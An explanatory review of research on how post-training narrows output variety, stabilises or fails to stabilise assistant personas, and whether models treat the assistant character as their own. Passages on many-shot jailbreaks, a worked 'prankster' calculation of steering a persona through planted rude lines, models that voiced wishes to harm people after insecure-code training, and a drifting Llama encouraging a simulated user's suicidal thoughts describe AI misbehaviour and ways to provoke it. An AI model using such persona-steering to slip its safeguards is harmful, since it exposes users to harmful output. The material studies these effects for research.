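Post-training could affect how widely the assistant's character varies, whether the model treats that character as its own, and whether a secret object is fixed when the assistant says it has thought of one. These are separate questions, and the evidence on them supports different conclusions.

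### How much the answers still vary

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers per question at temperature 1. Answers that shared enough word pairs were put in the same group. The base model's ten answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained one.

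Shared word pairs are a crude measure, because two paraphrases can count as different answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured differences in meaning. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

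| Training stage | Change in variety, Think | Change in variety, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left, compared with the base model | 38% | 34% |

Models that went straight from the base stage to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. The choice of example answers therefore seems to matter more than reinforcement learning, at least when the rewards come from checkable tasks rather than human ratings. The examples for the Think version came from just two other models. Switching off its reasoning didn't restore the variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights.

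Part of the loss of variety in answers occurs only because the model makes fewer mistakes. But when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained.

Post-training reduces variety more in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's setting, genre, main character's name and five other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once helped but didn't close the gap.

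Springer and colleagues describe a model's output as a weighted average over topics and other broad features of a text, rather than over characters. They argue that post-training should change how a model writes about each topic, but that it also concentrates the weights on a few topics. A training method that protects these weights removed about 85% of the gap in story variety for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, so this side effect is largely avoidable.

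But varied answers can come from a single speaker, just as one novelist can write many different stories. On a collection of conversations about contested values, the Think model's answers lost 78% of their variety but still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several viewpoints or just incoherence.

### Asking about the same traits again

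Giving a character the same questionnaire many times measures it more directly. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD, and each persona completed a self-report in 50 separate conversations. Differences between personas accounted for 92.3% of the variation in scores, while differences between conversations with an identical set-up accounted for 6.8%.

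Those percentages partly reflect the choice of personas. If someone measures the heights of toddlers and basketball players, nearly all the variation will be between the two groups, even though the players also differ among themselves. With three similar personas, a larger share of the variation would have been due to chance.

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting how far a persona's scores moved between two rounds of a personality questionnaire. When the researchers sampled the answers again without adding to the persona's story, the scores changed little, by an average of 0.064 for GPT-5.5 and 0.051 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When they added a life event to the story, the changes rose to 0.123 and 0.146. For Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model, the change rose from 0.025 to 0.205.

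Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models personas and multiple-choice questions, and found that changing the format of the prompt made the answers less stable than changing settings such as temperature did. A character that stays the same when a response is regenerated may therefore still shift when someone rewords the question.

Models have more trouble maintaining an assigned character in longer conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients who are depressed in one turn and cheerful in the next. Training models to stay consistent as a patient, a student or a conversation partner cut inconsistency by more than 55%. So post-training can make a particular character steadier if developers reward consistency.

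In all four studies, a prompt described the character, so the results show how closely a model follows such a description. They are less informative about the default assistant, whose character comes largely from the weights.

Traces of that default show up in the characters a model plays. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulations. At 3,846 decision points, they compared what a character did with what the model did without the persona. The six models kept to their personas, but they all pulled the stories towards flatter, cooler plots that left tensions unresolved.

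Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which five models took turns playing the same personas. A classifier identified the underlying model from the wording of the posts 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. Random guessing would identify the model about 20% of the time and the persona only about 2%, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Both the model and the persona clearly affected the wording, although the prompt mentioned only the persona.

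### Dependable without being chosen

A narrow distribution makes a character dependable because nearly every draw gives the same sort of speaker, but the model still hasn't chosen that character. The weights are the same for every user, so nothing at the start of a particular conversation selects a patient assistant over an impatient one. Similarly, a person with a calm temperament can be dependable without having decided to be calm.

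The difference matters in practice when something out of character gets into the text. In the earlier example, the prankster started with a probability of 10%. Suppose post-training reduces this to 0.1% and changes nothing else, so the helpful assistant is still rude 1% of the time and the prankster 40%.

| Rude lines so far | Prankster, starting at 10% | Prankster, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
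| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 98.5% |

Making the prankster a hundred times rarer delays the takeover by little more than one line. Most users would never notice the prankster, because the probability of a first rude line falls from 4.9% to about 1%. But a user who wants the prankster can write rude lines into the prompt as examples of the assistant's earlier replies, instead of waiting for the model to generate them.

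Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. These prompts contain a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and together the exchanges are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. If training had reduced the prankster's probability to zero, no amount of text could raise it, and rude lines would be slips by a helpful assistant.

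### A selected character that can still drift

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training in their persona selection account. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over characters, and each later training example raises the probability of characters who would have replied that way. The result is a new distribution over versions of the Assistant, not one fixed character. They say explicitly that chance and context still affect which version appears in a given conversation.

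The account explains some odd results of training. Models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it went on to generate statements about wanting to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts requested the insecure code. The code was much the same in both cases. An obliging programmer might write it on request, but slipping it in unasked fits a malicious one. Another model, trained to use archaic bird names, then gave the number of US states as 38, as a 19th-century speaker might.

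*The Assistant Axis* reports a search for this default character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model answer questions as 275 different characters, averaged its internal activity for each character, and found the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, roles such as consultant and reviewer were at one end of this direction, and roles such as bard, ghost and hermit were at the other. The default assistant was very close to the consultant end.

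Base models contain a similar direction. When the researchers pushed two base models along it and had them complete "My job is to", the completions more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. This fits the idea that post-training builds the assistant out of characters the base model could already portray.

The same study measured how closely assistants kept to their usual position during conversations. Other models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, for up to 15 turns. The assistants stayed near their usual position when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

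This is good evidence that long or odd conversations can shift a post-trained character, but it doesn't closely match the prankster calculation, in which each rude line adds to the evidence from earlier ones. In these conversations, the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the assistant's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the assistant had moved since its previous reply. That seems to fit one speaker reacting to the last remark at least as well as it fits a gradual change in who is speaking.

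When a prompt moved Qwen's activity further from the assistant's usual position in one turn, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question in the next (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range, jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona produced nearly 60% fewer harmful answers, and scores on four tests of ability didn't fall. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. All three models are well behind the leading assistants of late 2026, which may be harder to move away from that position.

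### Does the model treat the assistant as its own?

Even a completely steady assistant might be a part that the model plays, no more its own than any other. An actor, similarly, can play Hamlet every night for a year without coming to feel what Hamlet feels. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) sets out this reading for emotions. On its account, when an assistant seems sad, the model attributes a fictional state to a character and acts it out.

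One way to look for something more is to check whether the assistant's preferences affect text it isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin and assign a probability problem, which Claude likes, for heads, or planning to poison a city's water for tails. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

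So post-training changed how the model predicts the user's words as well as the assistant's. It is less certain that this reflects the assistant's preferences, because the disliked task in this example is harmful, and training that makes harmful text less likely in general could have a similar effect. The assistant also seems to be absent from some contexts. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might.

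#### Confidence in its own words

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, argue that post-training changes the model's relation to the character. In their terms, a simulating model predicts what a character will say, whereas an enacting model recognises that its own internal states will determine the words and that those words will become part of its input.

Their main measurement is entropy, which describes how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

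H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all tokens, and H is zero if one token has all the probability. The median H for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. A value of 0.02 corresponds to one token having about 99.7% of the probability and another having the rest, while 1.74 corresponds to a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also had five post-trained models answer the same 20 prompts and then process one another's answers. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The base version of Llama showed no such difference on the same texts. In Olmo 3 32B, the effect was essentially absent at the base stage. It appeared after the model learned to imitate example answers, at first only in the assistant's turns. Later training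 stages extended it to other text.

This shows that post-training makes a model process the assistant's words differently from everyone else's, whereas a base model treats the assistant as one speaker among many. It is weaker evidence that the model represents those words as its own actions. G. and Lindsey point out that training on other models' examples was enough to produce the effect. They suggest a simpler cause, in which post-training makes the model more confident about assistant text, so that text contains fewer surprises, which further raises the model's confidence. This loop could run without any sense of authorship. The models also had lower entropy on their own text when they were playing a pirate or a scientist, although for Llama the default assistant gave the lowest entropy.

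#### Who claims to have written what

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama 3.1 70B wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. The same model, acting as the default assistant or as one of the characters, then judged whether it had written each summary.

The assistant put the probability that it had written its own summaries at about 85%. It gave 89% for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's. It was also confident that it had written summaries that came from the base model, so it seems to recognise the sort of thing it would write rather than what it has actually written. The characters also claimed their own text, with an average probability of 78%, so an instruction such as "You are a pirate" largely changes what the model claims as its own.

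For characters with a strong style, the best predictor of whether they would claim a text was how much more predictable they found it than the assistant did. The researcher tried the other 22 characters as the standard of comparison. The assistant ranked among the three best standards for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but near the bottom for characters that resembled it. This suggests that a pirate character's judgement involves something like comparing how likely the pirate and the assistant are to have written the text. But the evidence is a set of correlations in one model, and even if the assistant serves as a standard of comparison, it isn't necessarily the model's self.

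#### An assistant inside the pirate

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that playing another character does not replace the assistant in the small model Gemma 3 4B. We would expect it to if the assistant were one character among many. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, each associated with some recognisable effect on the text. They compared replies by the default assistant, replies by four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories about invented characters.

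At the middle layer that Danilov and colleagues studied, the assistant shared 44 features with the personas and only seven with the stories. Amplifying some features brought out the assistant, and a persona that had already begun to speak would stop and comment on how it might play the part. At the two later layers, such features were active in the personas but absent from the stories. These later-layer differences rest on only five features at one layer and two at the other, but the researchers report confirming their key findings on a second small model.

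On this evidence, the janitor is the assistant with a janitor's manner added, whereas a character in a story is someone the assistant describes. Danilov and colleagues also identified a state that accompanies role-play and storytelling, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode. It sometimes appeared in ordinary conversations when users expressed strong emotions, and the assistant became theatrical. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama entered it gradually over several turns.

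### A peaked distribution or a standing disposition

Defenders of the superposition picture can accept nearly all of this. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that at any moment only a tiny fraction of the possible characters have a probability much above zero, so the picture always allowed a sharply peaked distribution. Post-training sharpens the peak, and jailbreaks and drift show that the rest of the distribution is still there. The picture also explains why traits that nobody trained, such as where a pirate grew up, can change from one regeneration to the next.

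Critics object that the assistant has an advantage over the other characters a model could play. *role playing vs self modelling*, a post on LessWrong, compares the assistant with a simulated John F. Kennedy. A model that believes it is Kennedy will soon find evidence against this, since it can't sign a cheque or phone his wife but knows every common programming language. If it believes it is an AI assistant, it will find the users, files and Python interpreters it should expect. Training on real tasks should therefore favour the assistant as a self-description, because it is much closer to the truth. The post concedes that many of the assistant's other traits are arbitrary and that developers can choose them.

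This argument is plausible but largely untested. The post predicts that it would be hard to train a model on coding tasks and have it keep believing it was Kennedy, and nobody seems to have tried. The argument is also about what a model would accurately believe about its situation, so it leaves open most of what people mean by character, such as patience or honesty.

There is better evidence that a character can be built deep into the weights. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections by an ethical assistant into about 10% of a model's training documents, from the start of training. Later training attached this character to the assistant's turns in a chat. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the model chose the risky option less often than one trained on the same reflections only near the end of its initial training. The gap was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and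 about 19 in one with three billion parameters. A character of this kind is a disposition the model already has when a conversation begins.

The two descriptions are compatible, since a disposition to speak as one character most of the time is also a distribution peaked on that character. The dispute is about which description misleads less. "Superposition" suggests a set of rival characters from which one will be drawn, which is a poor description of an assistant helping someone debug a program. Danilov and colleagues' results also suggest that many assigned characters aren't rivals of the assistant. "Disposition" suggests something stable, so it fits poorly with the conversations in which Llama drifted.

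An experiment could separate these two explanations more sharply by inserting one rude reply under the assistant's name and following it with 20 turns of ordinary questions. If the model treats the reply as evidence about who is speaking, the reply's effect should fade only as polite lines accumulate. If the model instead returns to a built-in temperament, the effect should disappear almost at once.

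### A steady host with no secret

Resolving that dispute wouldn't settle whether the assistant has a hidden object. The models that failed most of their fork tests when the software discarded their reasoning were all post-trained assistants. They could be equally polite in every copy of a game and still reveal PLANET in one copy and confirm GARDEN in another.

A model's weights are a good place to store a character, which is supposed to be the same in every conversation, but they can't by themselves provide a secret object that is supposed to differ from one game of twenty questions to the next.

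Narrowing does push models towards naming the same thing every time. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. In every case, the post-trained model repeated a single topic much more often than the base model did. G. and Lindsey describe this as committing to a topic before the first word of the reply. The counts alone show only that the topic was predictable, but a further experiment adds to the evidence.

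The researchers began Llama's reply with the words "Haggis is", then asked it whether someone else had written the opening. Across five subjects, Llama gave "yes" a probability of 56% to 99%. Haggis is a valid answer to the request, so the model was apparently detecting that it would have named a different food. The researchers then replaced the part of the cache covering the user's message with the corresponding part from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "yes" fell below 1% in four of the five subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

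The model therefore seems to compare its reply with something it computed while processing the request. The replacement doesn't show that this something was an intention, because the substituted request mentioned haggis, and the model may only have been checking whether the user had asked for it. Llama also stated its favourite food immediately, so the experiment didn't test whether it could keep a choice secret throughout a game.

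Even if post-training could make an assistant favour one answer in twenty questions, a returning player would soon guess it. Post-training can thus make an assistant's character more dependable without giving it a hidden answer it can use in the game.
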